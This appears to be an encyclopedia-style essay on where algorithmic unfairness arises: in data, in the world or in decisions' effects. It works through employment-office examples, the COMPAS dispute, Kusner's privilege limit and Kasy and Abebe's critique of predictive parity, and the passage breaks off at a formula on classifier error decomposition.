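# Where algorithmic unfairness arises: in the data, in the world, or in what decisions do to people

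## What does it mean to say that only a system's decisions can be unfair?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when it is fair to use automated predictions to make decisions about people. Banks use such predictions to choose borrowers, courts use them when setting bail, and public agencies use them to decide who gets scarce help. The computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and economists who study the subject have no common definition of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* takes the term to have no special moral meaning. On this view, the question is whether a particular use of an algorithm is fair in the ordinary sense, which people also disagree about.

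Writers disagree partly about where unfairness arises. A prediction comes in the middle of a process that starts with how people live and what an institution records about them, and ends with what the institution does and what happens to them afterwards. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) places unfairness late in this process, arguing that the prediction "is not what creates (un)fairness"; the decision about how to use it does. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) places it earlier, arguing that unfairness "commonly originates in the training data", the past records from which a model learns. The view that only decisions can be unfair combines several claims that can be true or false separately, so anyone testing it must first separate them.

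### An employment office

An employment office might score people who have just lost their jobs and use the scores to decide who gets a place on a training course. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, study this case using records from the Swiss public employment service.

The process begins in the world, where men and women have different work histories, employers respond to them differently, and some people look after children while they look for work. The Swiss sample covers roughly 100,000 unemployed people aged 24 to 55, with records from 2003. In this sample, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, as did 35.7% of citizens and 51.5% of non-citizens. Each of these differences between groups is a disparity, a term that leaves open whether the difference is unfair.

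The office then records data about each person in a file. The data include a protected attribute, A, which is a characteristic on which discrimination is prohibited or morally suspect. Here A is gender. The other features, X, include education and employment history. A model uses A and X to compute a score, R, which estimates the person's risk of long-term unemployment. The office then makes a decision, D, either to give the person a training place (D = 1) or not (D = 0). Finally, the outcome, Y, is 1 if the person becomes long-term unemployed and 0 if not.

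The same model and the same risk scores can lead to opposite decisions. Zezulka and Genin describe policy "doves", who send the people at highest risk on training courses, and "hawks", who regard those people as hopeless cases and withhold training from them in the name of efficiency. Real offices differ in a similar way. The Flemish service has used risk scores only to help staff decide whom to contact first, while the Austrian service planned to sort people into good, middling and bad prospects and concentrate its support on the middling group.

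Before the office adopts the model, caseworkers use their own judgment to make decisions. Researchers can compute R from old files, but R does not influence D. Adopting the model adds one causal link, from R to D. Since Y comes after D, the model in this simple picture can change what happens to people only by changing decisions.

### Observing a decision and making one

Each jobless person has two potential outcomes, whatever the office decides. Y(1) is what would happen with a training place, and Y(0) is what would happen without one. The effect of training on that person is the difference between the two outcomes. Nobody sees both, because the office either gives the person a place or does not.

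Filling the gap by comparing people who had training with people who did not can give badly wrong results. Suppose an office has 1,000 clients, half of them hard to place and half easy. Without training, 70% of the hard group and 20% of the easy group become long-term unemployed; training lowers each figure by ten percentage points. Caseworkers send 400 of the hard group and 100 of the easy group on the course. Of the 500 trainees, 250 (50%) become long-term unemployed, compared with 150 (30%) of the 500 others. Training looks harmful, although it helps both groups. The overall rate would be 35% if the office trained everybody and 45% if it trained nobody.

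The standard notation distinguishes these quantities. P(Y = 1 | D = 1) is the probability of long-term unemployment among people observed to have had training, which is 50% in the example. P(Y = 1 | do(D = 1)) is the probability if someone intervenes and sets D to 1 for everyone, overriding whatever normally determines it, which is 35%. The two probabilities differ when whatever determines who gets training also affects people's job prospects. A lottery for training places would make them equal, since trainees and non-trainees would then differ only by chance.

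A risk score has this problem too. A model trained on old files estimates how likely people are to stay unemployed under the old decisions, not how job training would affect them. Zezulka and Genin raise this objection to the Austrian plan, whose advocates say that support would do little for people with very good or very bad prospects. People with high scores may simply resemble people whom the office used to place in ineffective programmes.

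### Three claims in one

The strongest reading of "only decisions can be unfair" is the output-only claim, that unfairness can arise only in a system's own outputs. For the employment office, the outputs are the scores and the training decisions, and on the strictest version only the decisions count. On this view, the gap between women's and men's unemployment may be regrettable and the files may be full of mistakes, but neither is unfair.

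The claim that only a system's decisions can be unfair is about which things can be unfair, not what causes unfairness. Suppose past caseworkers underrated mothers, and a model trained on their decisions does the same. *Identifying the desert decision rule* describes how recorded decisions reflect old discrimination and how a model that predicts them passes it on. A defender of the claim can accept this account, because skewed files might cause unfair decisions without being unfair themselves, just as a bent ruler causes bad measurements without being a bad measurement. To refute the claim, a critic needs a case in which the data or the world is unfair regardless of what the office then does.

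*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* gives a good reason for a weaker claim, that a prediction model should not be called fair or unfair on its own. Its argument depends on the cut-off, the score at which an institution starts to treat people differently. If the cut-off moves while the model stays the same, decisions that were fair may become unfair. This has no bearing on whether the labour market or the data are unfair.

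The impact account makes a different claim, that a system's decisions and their effects on people create unfairness. Zezulka and Genin write that "it is our policies and their effects that are just or unjust". They also describe long-standing structural inequalities in the labour market and want policy to reduce the unjust ones, so they plainly think something was unjust before the office scored anyone. The quotation alone could be mistaken for the output-only claim.

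Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, separate the two ideas even more clearly. They judge public programmes by their effects, but they also hold that people in disadvantaged groups have suffered discrimination before anyone collects the data. In one example, a society discriminates against a minority, and a subsidy helps people move to a neighbourhood with good transport. The subsidy adds $100,000 to a minority member's income over ten years and $150,000 to a majority member's. A planner with one subsidy who wants the largest total income gives it to the majority member. Kusner and colleagues would limit how much anyone may gain from a programme because of group membership. The discrimination exists whatever the planner does, but the planner's choice can add to the majority's advantage.

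The remaining claim is that assessing whether a system is fair means comparing the world with the system to the world without it. Zezulka and Genin propose measuring an inequality such as the gender gap before the office adopts the model and forecasting what it will be afterwards. They do not insist on a single correct measure of inequality. The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe take a related approach, which *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) summarises as a concern with the causal impact of algorithms on inequality. It is hard to choose the baseline, that is, which world counts as the one "without" the system. Someone who thinks the labour market is already unjust can accept this method, since they have every reason to want to know whether the office will make the injustice worse.

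That comparison requires more than knowing what a decision does for each person. Suppose training lowers everyone's risk of unemployment by ten percentage points, and the office has 500 places to divide among 500 men and 500 women. The old procedure gives men 300 places and women 200, while the new system gives men 200 and women 300. Each place still lowers the recipient's risk by ten points, and the overall unemployment rate stays the same, but the women's rate falls by two points and the men's rises by two. If women started with the higher rate, as in Switzerland, the gap shrinks by four points, about the size of the gap in the Swiss data.

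The output-only claim also does not imply the impact account. Suppose the office refuses a woman a place on the course because she is a woman, and the course would not have helped her find work anyway. Someone who believes that only decisions can be unfair can still call this one unfair because of the office's reason for refusing her.

### What caused the decision, and what the decision caused

This woman might want to know whether the office would have given her a place if she had been a man, and whether she would have found work if it had given her one. The first question is about what led to D, and the second is about what followed from it.

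Much of the research on causation and discrimination is about what led to a decision, whereas the impact account is about the decision's effects. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) ask in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, "Was group membership the cause of rejection?" *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) proposes asking whether the protected attribute has a causal effect on a decision instead of whether the decision is discriminatory. A test of this kind is called a causal fairness criterion. The best known is counterfactual fairness, which requires that the prediction about a person would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different.

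One answer does not determine the other. In the case of the useless course, gender caused the refusal, but the refusal changed nothing. If the office instead assigned places by lottery but held the course in the evening, when people with small children cannot come, gender would have no influence on who gets a place. The places would still benefit men more if more of the women had small children to look after.

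Both lines of work use the word "intervention", but in different senses, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) offers criteria "centered around the notion of *interventions*", which concern the influence of a protected attribute, or of a proxy for it such as a name, on a prediction (D under do(A = a)). Kusner and colleagues use the word for programmes, such as a housing subsidy, and ask how these affect outcomes (Y under do(D = d)). They also combine both changes in one expression, Y(a, z), the outcome a person would have with group membership a under an assignment z of the programme. It is therefore safest to check which variable someone proposes to set.

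The evidence also differs. An office can assign training places at random and observe the effects, but it cannot assign gender at random. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* acknowledges that showing a protected attribute caused a decision would generally require manipulating the attribute experimentally. Researchers can change the name on a file, but that tests the effect of the name rather than the attribute itself.

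*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) sorts the popular causal definitions into the same two families, those that limit the effects of protected characteristics on decisions and those that limit the effects of decisions on disparities. It proves that imposing a definition from either family almost always leads to a policy that has an alternative preferred by every stakeholder within a broad class of preferences. In its college admissions example, that class covers everyone who is neutral or positive about academic preparedness and about diversity. The result should worry defenders of the impact account a little, because even a rule about effects, such as a cap on one kind of disparity, can produce effects that nobody in that class would choose.

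### The COMPAS dispute

Neither causal question was at issue in the controversy that gave the field its shape. COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by the company Northpointe, that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats every score above 4 as "higher risk" and reports these results:

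| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Scored low risk, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe responded by citing the last row, which shows that a higher-risk score was about equally good evidence of reoffending in both groups. ProPublica agreed that the figure was about 60% for both, but still considered the tool biased because its mistakes affected the two groups so unequally.

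Other defenders of the tool appealed to calibration, the property that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group, at the rate the score states. COMPAS scores are ranks and state no rate, so only the comparison between groups applies to them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds that COMPAS approximately passes it. She also shows why the parties could not both have what they wanted. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of those scored higher risk who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then, in any group,

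FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose PPV is 60% and FNR is 35% in both groups. A base rate of 51% then requires a false positive rate of 45%, while a base rate of 39% requires one of 28%. The group with more reoffenders has more people correctly scored as higher risk. Equal PPV means false alarms make up the same share of higher-risk scores in both groups, so that group must also have more false alarms, and they fall on a smaller pool of people who do not reoffend. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool raises no false alarms.

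Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem about the scores themselves, with no cut-off. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, however the scores are produced. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that replacing the algorithm with human predictions would therefore not remove the trade-off.

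*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that calibration and equal error rates can coexist when base rates differ, although people often summarise these results by calling the two incompatible. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and each has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 20%. In the first group, 80% of those above the cut-off and 20% of those below it will have the outcome; in the second, about 73% and 14% will. If those percentages are used as the scores, every score is accurate for the people who have it, and the error rates match exactly. But the equality Northpointe relied on does not hold, since being above the cut-off means an 80% chance of the outcome in one group and 73% in the other. The average scores that Kleinberg and colleagues want to equalise also differ.

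*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces a mistake in the Broward County figures to how ProPublica built its dataset, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake also changes the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffend, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that ProPublica complained of remains.

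Every number in the dispute describes a relation between race (A), the score (R) and the outcome (Y), and none of them shows whether race caused a score. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) applies causal methods to the COMPAS data and finds that the dataset itself is racially biased and that models such as COMPAS make the bias worse.

The decision, D, is missing too. Chouldechova imagines one, in which a court gives higher-risk defendants the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everyone else the shortest. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants then equals the difference in length between the two sentences times the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates and sentences twelve months apart, it is about two and a half months. If the court gave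 everyone the same sentence, this difference would disappear, but the error rates would not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more drastic change, in which officials use the scores to decide who receives beneficial services. The false positives would then be people who got help they did not need, and more of them would be Black.

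## Why judge fairness by what decisions do to people?

Suppose two employment offices use the same risk score and have identical groups of clients, each with 500 women and 500 men. At each office, the score places 300 women and 200 men in a high-risk group. Without training, high-risk clients have a 70% chance of long-term unemployment, and the others have a 20% chance. Training lowers anyone's chance by ten percentage points, and each office can train 500 people. One office trains its high-risk clients. The other gives up on its high-risk clients and trains the low-risk ones.

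| | Women's long-term unemployment | Men's long-term unemployment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets training | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| High-risk clients get training | 44% | 36% | 8 points |
| Low-risk clients get training | 46% | 34% | 12 points |

In both offices, 400 of the 1,000 clients become long-term unemployed. An auditor who tested the score on files from before anyone had training would also get the same results for both offices. A high-risk score would be right 70% of the time for both women and men, and the false positive rate would be 36% for women and 20% for men. But one office narrows the gap between women and men while the other widens it. The main argument for the impact account is that no statistic about the score can show which office does which.

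Judges in Kentucky began to consult a risk assessment before setting bail. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites research showing that the change helped white defendants more than Black ones, although the tool was no more biased than the judges' own discretion. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban counties. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. The disparity came from the difference between counties, which an audit of the tool alone would have missed.

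An accurate prediction also does not guarantee that anyone benefits. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending the job programme with the largest estimated benefit for each client. The caseworkers mostly ignored it. An early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin appears to have had little or no effect on students. By contrast, a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. Liu and colleagues conclude that adopting a predictive system is a policy change and that institutions should evaluate it as one.

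### Discriminatory predictions and discriminatory impacts

*Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact* (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two problems. The discriminatory prediction problem is how to reduce discrimination in a model's predictions. Whoever runs the model fully controls these and can adjust them until they meet some definition of fairness. The discriminatory impact problem is how to reduce discrimination in impacts, which are real events that result jointly from decisions someone controls and factors they don't. For example, a law school decides whom to admit, but its graduates' salaries also depend on employers, who may discriminate.

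Their solution is a rule for a planner who can give a programme to a limited number of people. Let z be the full list of who gets it, and let Yᵢ(a, z) be the outcome for person i, with group membership a, under that list. Higher values of Y are better here. The planner chooses z to maximise the sum of everyone's expected outcomes, within the budget, subject to a limit on privilege:

E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, z)] − E[Yᵢ(a′, z)] < τ, for every person i and every other group a′.

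The first term is the outcome person i can expect as they are, and the second is the outcome the same person could expect as a member of another group. The first minus the second must be less than τ, but the second can exceed the first by any amount. Kusner and colleagues decided against limiting the absolute difference because that would also rule out plans under which a disadvantaged person would have done better with a different race, and they want to help those people.

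The housing subsidy from their 2018 preprint shows how the limit can change a decision. Kusner and colleagues give this equation for a person's income over ten years, in thousands of dollars:

Yᵢ = Xᵢ + 100Zᵢ + 50Zᵢ × 1[Aᵢ = w] + Uᵢ.

X measures professional qualifications, Z is 1 for a person who gets the subsidy, w is the majority group, and U is random variation that averages zero. The equation gives the gains described earlier, 150 for the majority member and 100 for the minority member, so without a limit on privilege the majority member gets the subsidy. But that person then earns 50 more than they would have as a member of the minority, so any limit of 50 or less rules out this choice. The planner must then give the subsidy to the minority member, which makes total income 50 lower than it would be without the limit.

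The preprint misstates the condition for who gets the subsidy. It says the majority member gets it if X₁ < X₂ + 50, where person 1 belongs to the minority, which implies that a sufficiently well-qualified minority member could get it instead. But in the equation, both people's qualifications count towards total income whoever gets the subsidy, so they cancel out. The stated condition would suit a planner who cared only about the recipient's income. A planner who maximises total income would never give the subsidy to the minority member, whatever their qualifications, which makes the example a stronger argument for a limit than the preprint suggests.

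The 2019 version avoids the slip by giving both people the same qualifications. It also adds interference, which occurs when a decision about one person changes another's outcome. When one person moves away, others follow, property prices fall, and the person left behind loses out. The figures are now annual incomes five years later:

| | Majority member | Minority member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
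| Majority member gets the subsidy | $100,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| Minority member gets the subsidy | $60,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |

The total is now the same whichever person gets the subsidy. Kusner and colleagues treat each person as a stand-in for what the other would have been with a different race, and they set the limit on how far ahead either can be at $0. Giving the subsidy to the majority member breaks this limit because it puts that person $90,000 ahead, while giving it to the minority member is allowed because that person is still $10,000 behind.

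This check covers only the person who gets the subsidy, although the rule applies to everyone. When the minority member gets it, the majority member is still $10,000 ahead, and that breaks a limit of $0 too. The check also compares someone who has the subsidy with someone who does not. If the two are compared in the same position, the majority member is $50,000 ahead whether both have the subsidy ($100,000 against $50,000) or neither does ($60,000 against $10,000). On these numbers, the planner cannot reduce that gap by changing who gets the subsidy.

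Kusner and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that, in general, a low limit on privilege cannot be met if belonging to the majority adds a fixed amount to a person's outcome whatever the programme does. They blame the programme, and they have a point, since a subsidy that does nothing about the source of an advantage is the wrong way to remove it. But a planner can then break the limit without having done anything to create the advantage.

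Kusner and colleagues also apply the method to 345 New York City high schools. They imagine that the government will pay for calculus teachers at 25 schools and wants as many students as possible to take college entrance exams. Because students sometimes take classes at nearby schools, a teacher at one school can affect results at its neighbours. In the 2019 version, all but two of the teachers go to majority-white schools when there is no limit on privilege. Under a strict limit, they go to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools. These results come from a statistical model fitted to existing records, and nobody has tested whether the teachers would have the predicted effect.

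### What the usual definitions leave out

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, criticise the standard definitions of fairness more directly. Under most of these definitions, an algorithm is fair if it treats people of equal "merit" equally, whichever group they belong to. Merit here means whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity or a defendant's risk of reoffending, as distinct from the outcome that matters to the person affected, such as income or time in jail. Kasy and Abebe focus on predictive parity, the requirement that the people an algorithm selects have the same average merit in every group. Northpointe cited this kind of equality in defence of COMPAS.

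Their first objection is that such definitions accept any inequality that merit can justify, no matter how the differences in merit arose. Suppose 80% of one group of applicants and 60% of another would be productive. An employer who cannot tell individuals apart, but finds both groups worth employing on average, hires everybody. Predictive parity fails because 80% of the workers hired from the first group are productive, compared with 60% from the second. Now the employer gets a perfect test and employs only productive people, so predictive parity holds. But 20% of the first group and 40% of the second have lost their jobs, which creates an employment gap that did not exist before.

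They also object that the definitions don't account for inequality outside the algorithm. In their example, one group starts with an advantage worth as much as a job. A subsidy leads an employer to hire everyone from the disadvantaged group but only the productive half of the advantaged group. Abolishing the subsidy restores predictive parity, since the employer then hires only productive people from both groups. But it also doubles the gap in average outcomes, from half the value of a job to the full value.

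The remaining objection is that comparing groups hides inequality within them. Kasy and Abebe imagine a law that requires predictive parity from an employer whose recruits from one group are less productive on average. The employer complies by no longer hiring the less productive half of that group. This achieves parity but makes those people worse off and no one better off, since nobody in the other group gains a job.

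Kasy and Abebe chose the numbers in these examples to produce a conflict, so the examples don't prove that predictive parity usually increases inequality. But they do show that predictive parity can hold while a gap doubles, which makes it an unreliable guide to what an algorithm does to people.

Kasy and Abebe propose asking what causal effect an algorithm has on inequality. An evaluator chooses an outcome, a population and a measure, such as the difference between two groups' average incomes or the variance of income across everyone. The algorithm's effect is the value of that measure under the algorithm minus its value under the procedure it is being compared with. They call this approach consequentialist, meaning that it judges an algorithm by its results. They apply it to the COMPAS data, with jail time as the outcome, and compare the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives.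 One lowers every Black defendant's score by a point and raises every white defendant's by a point, and the other predicts reoffending perfectly.

| | Reoffended, among those scored above 4 (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Racial gap in jail time | Middle half of all defendants spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted scores | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 days | 23.8 days |
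| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 days | 25.0 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 days | 59.9 days |

Predictive parity improves from each row to the next. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality also increases at each step, both between and within races, but their figures only partly support this. Moving from adjusted to actual scores almost doubles the racial gap, while moving to perfect prediction leaves the gap about the same and mainly increases the spread among defendants. The estimates also depend on the assumption that chance alone determines who gets a high score among defendants who look alike in the data, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

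In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of bias encode the decision-maker's interests, such as profit. In one of Kasy's examples, a company uses an algorithm to promote the employees who will add most to profits. It passes over a Black woman because it predicts that she is likely to have children, and a Black man because he is likely to have elderly relatives to look after. An economist testifies that there was no discrimination, since the algorithm maximised profits as intended. Meanwhile, a university admits minority students with slightly lower predicted grades to correct for their underrepresentation, and an auditor finds it biased. Kasy thinks that any definition supporting both verdicts protects the wrong people.

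Kasy backs the argument with a theorem. Let M be 1 for a productive applicant and 0 for an unproductive one, and let w be the wage, as a fraction of what a productive worker earns for the company. Let L be the profit per applicant that the company loses compared with a company that knew everyone's productivity. Then, for applicants with the same productivity m, the difference between the two groups' hiring rates is at most

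L / min(w, 1 − w) × (1/q₁ + 1/q₀),

where q₁ is the share of all applicants who belong to one group and have productivity m, and q₀ is the same share for the other group.

The difference approaches zero as L does, and a similar bound applies to predictive parity. A company that makes almost the maximum profit therefore nearly satisfies both kinds of fairness, and the impossibility results that dominated the COMPAS dispute no longer matter.

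How much this proves depends on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose w is 0.5, the two groups are equally large, and half of each is productive. If the company makes the wrong decision about 1% of applicants, the hiring rates can differ by at most eight percentage points. If it is wrong about 15%, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it places no limit on the difference. COMPAS wrongly rated about 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, so the theorem has little bearing on tools like it. A company can make the best possible use of poor information and still violate these definitions, as Kasy accepts. When prediction is imperfect, a fairness requirement can cost the company money, and is then hard to describe as merely a requirement to maximise profit.

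A narrower version of the argument still holds. However accurate the predictions are, definitions that compare people of equal merit do not address why merit is unequal, or whether rewarding it makes badly off people worse off. Kasy notes that demographic parity differs because it requires equal selection rates regardless of merit. But it still concerns decisions rather than outcomes. If women start out worse off and a job helps everyone equally, giving women and men the same share of jobs leaves women just as far behind.

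Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, now thinks that asking whether an algorithm's statistics are fair is "effectively a category error", because fairness is a property of the whole institution that makes the decisions. Two students may have the same predicted risk of dropping out of college, one because of trouble with the coursework and the other because of plans to start a well-funded company. Extra tutoring would help the first student much more, but checking that a model predicts dropout equally well for every group would not reveal this difference.

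A decision system can also do serious harm when its statistics are equal across groups. Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it would still be an open question whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not yet committed. Narayanan cites a survey in which respondents chose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. Their answers implied that even short periods in jail are so harmful that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. A fairness audit that compares Black and white defendants could not show this, because the comparison doesn't test whether detention is justified.

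Narayanan thinks unequal error rates can alert people to a discriminatory institution, but should be treated as symptoms to investigate. Narayanan also thinks that more than outcomes matters. Some of the essay's complaints are about people who cannot understand or appeal a decision, or who are demeaned by an automated job interview. The impact account has difficulty explaining these complaints unless it counts more than jobs, money and jail time as effects on people.

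### Is this still a theory of fairness?

Even when we judge fairness by effects, we need to distinguish "fair" from "good on the whole" and "equal", as the two employment offices show. Suppose an office gives all 500 places to women. Women's long-term unemployment falls from 50% to 40%, men's stays at 40%, and the gap disappears. As before, 400 clients become long-term unemployed, so this plan does as well as the other two on total unemployment, and it does best on the gap between women and men. Yet it turns away men with a 70% risk to make room for women with a 20% risk, and those men could reasonably call it unfair.

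Kasy and Abebe's concern with inequality inside groups suggests a reply. After training, clients' risks range from 10% to 70% under the women-only plan, but only from 20% to 60% if the office trains its high-risk clients. An evaluator who measures inequality across all individuals would therefore choose to train the high-risk clients. Both measures concern effects, but they lead to different plans. To choose between them, the evaluator needs a view about which inequalities are objectionable, and information about effects cannot provide that view.

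Kasy contrasts a fairness paradigm with a welfare paradigm and recommends the latter, in which an evaluator adds up everyone's welfare, usually giving more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Kasy acknowledges that this changes the question. The drawback is that unfairness no longer has a meaning of its own. An office that leaves half its training places empty through incompetence lowers welfare, but if everyone had the same chance of a place, it is odd to say that the office treated anyone unfairly.

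Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, use welfare to interpret fairness rather than to replace it. They ask how much weight a planner would have to give each person's welfare for a bank's lending decisions to be the best possible. Suppose a richer and a poorer applicant have the same credit score, so the bank treats them alike, but a loan would do the poorer applicant twice as much good. The bank's decisions are then best only for a planner who gives the richer applicant's welfare twice the weight. Imposing a fairness requirement on the bank changes these implied weights. The calculation shows whose interests a lending rule favours, but not which weights would be fair.

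Kusner and colleagues use a single rule that represents welfare as the sum of expected outcomes and fairness, separately, as the limit on privilege. They need both because pursuing equality alone could lead to terrible policies. The 2018 preprint gives the example of removing unfairness by crashing the economy so that everyone has an income of zero.

### Wrongs and misfortunes

People can suffer the same loss without having the same grounds for complaint. If a flood destroys workplaces that employ mostly women, the gender gap in unemployment widens, but no one has wronged the women who lose their jobs. The impact account handles this case easily because it covers only losses that result from a decision, and no decision caused the flood.

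Decisions also cause losses that are not wrongs. With 500 places and 1,000 clients, every office leaves 500 people untrained, and each has a risk of unemployment ten points higher than with a place. Three women might miss out for different reasons. One loses a fair lottery, one has a lower risk than the people chosen ahead of her, and an official rejects the third for being a woman. Missing out has the same effect on each woman's job prospects, but only the third has an obvious complaint of discrimination, because of the reason she was rejected.

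A defender of the impact account could point to the larger pattern. An official who repeatedly rejects women creates a gap between women and men that a fair lottery would not be expected to produce. This defense works if the official has many cases or influences other offices. It fails for a single rejection, or when the official's prejudice against women happens to cancel out a colleague's prejudice against men. In the second case, the overall gap is zero although both officials are discriminating.

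Kusner and colleagues have a better answer, because their limit depends on whether a person's advantage is due to their group. But applying it requires working out what would have happened to the same person with a different race or sex. This involves the causes of an outcome as well as the effects of a decision, so their version of the impact account uses part of the causal approach it might seem to replace. Kasy gives discrimination a smaller role, as one of the mechanisms that can produce unequal welfare. On that view, the official who rejects women matters because of the damage done, so it is hard to say what was wrong if the course would not have helped them anyway.

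Someone could avoid this result by counting an unfair rejection as a bad effect in itself. The account would then match most people's judgements but explain almost nothing, because it is meant to explain what makes a decision unfair by its effects, and one of those effects would now be that the decision was unfair. Counting distress or humiliation instead would avoid this circularity, but would leave out people who never learn why an office rejected them.

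The impact account is therefore most convincing as a claim about evidence. Nobody can judge a system without knowing what it does to people, and measures of predictive accuracy and parity do not provide that knowledge. To be a complete theory of unfairness, the account also needs a principle for deciding which losses give people grounds for complaint.

### Who defends the output-only claim?

None of these writers fully defends the claim that unfairness can arise only in a system's own outputs. Their arguments for looking at effects mostly start from earlier injustice. Kusner and colleagues design programmes to counteract discrimination that people have already suffered. Kasy and Abebe criticise standard definitions of fairness for accepting existing inequalities. Narayanan calls Amazon's choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery unjust because it perpetuated the effects of past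 racial injustice, although the company said it had considered only cost and efficiency.

*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* comes closest to the output-only claim when it says that a prediction model "as such cannot be the reason for unfairness". It also lists biased datasets and systematic measurement errors among the circumstances that can lead to unfairness, though a defender of the claim could treat these as mere causes of unfairness. But the paper says that fairness is a property of the entire system, the model together with the rule for using it, and it never denies that the society around the system can be unjust.

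Part of the disagreement is about words. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* describes a rival proposal that uses "fairness" for the statistical properties of predictions and "justice" for the distribution of goods. Someone using these terms can call an unequal labour market unjust but not unfair, while agreeing with everyone else about what is wrong with it. The claim that only outputs can be unfair is more than a choice of words only if its defender also denies that people have grounds for complaint about biased records or unequal opportunities before a system acts on them.

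## Can data be biased before anyone acts on them?

An employment office may hold misleading files on people before it scores anyone. A prejudiced employer may have written an unfair reference, or the office's form may have no place to record that childcare limits when someone can work. Many writers think that unfairness enters through such records, and that a model trained on them only passes it on. But records can be wrong in several ways, and fixing one fault may not fix another.

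### How records misrepresent people

Some datasets leave people out. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes a tool for sharpening blurred photographs that turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. The developers had used mostly photographs of white people. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and said that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African.

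A sample can also be unrepresentative because of who reaches an institution. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, discuss a score that helps American hospitals decide which heart-failure patients need intensive care. It gives Black patients lower risks because fewer of them died in the hospitals that supplied the data. One possible reason is that the Black patients admitted there had better access to care than most. If so, the score might underestimate the risk to Black patients in a hospital that serves poorer people.

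Other records cover everyone but are less accurate for one group. Stinson mentions blood-oxygen monitors that often miss dangerous oxygen levels in people with dark skin, because the makers calibrated them on lighter skin. Arrest records are a similarly flawed measure of crime. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which skews the data against Black Americans.

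A model trained to reproduce past judgements also reproduces their errors. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a hypothetical company that trains a model on its employees' performance reviews and then uses it to filter job applicants. Suppose the company has 100 men and 100 women, half of each are good at the job, and reviewers recognise all 50 good men but only 40 of the 50 good women. A model that reproduces these reviews perfectly misses one good woman in five, but an auditor who takes the reviews as the truth will find no errors for either sex.

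A record can also be correct but a poor proxy for what matters. Liu and colleagues distinguish targets that nobody can observe, such as all the crimes people commit, from targets that institutions could measure but usually don't, such as a patient's detailed health needs. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that a model can pass group fairness tests while predicting the wrong quantity.

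Collecting more data helps with only some of these faults. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the difference between two groups' error rates into three parts:

difference = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

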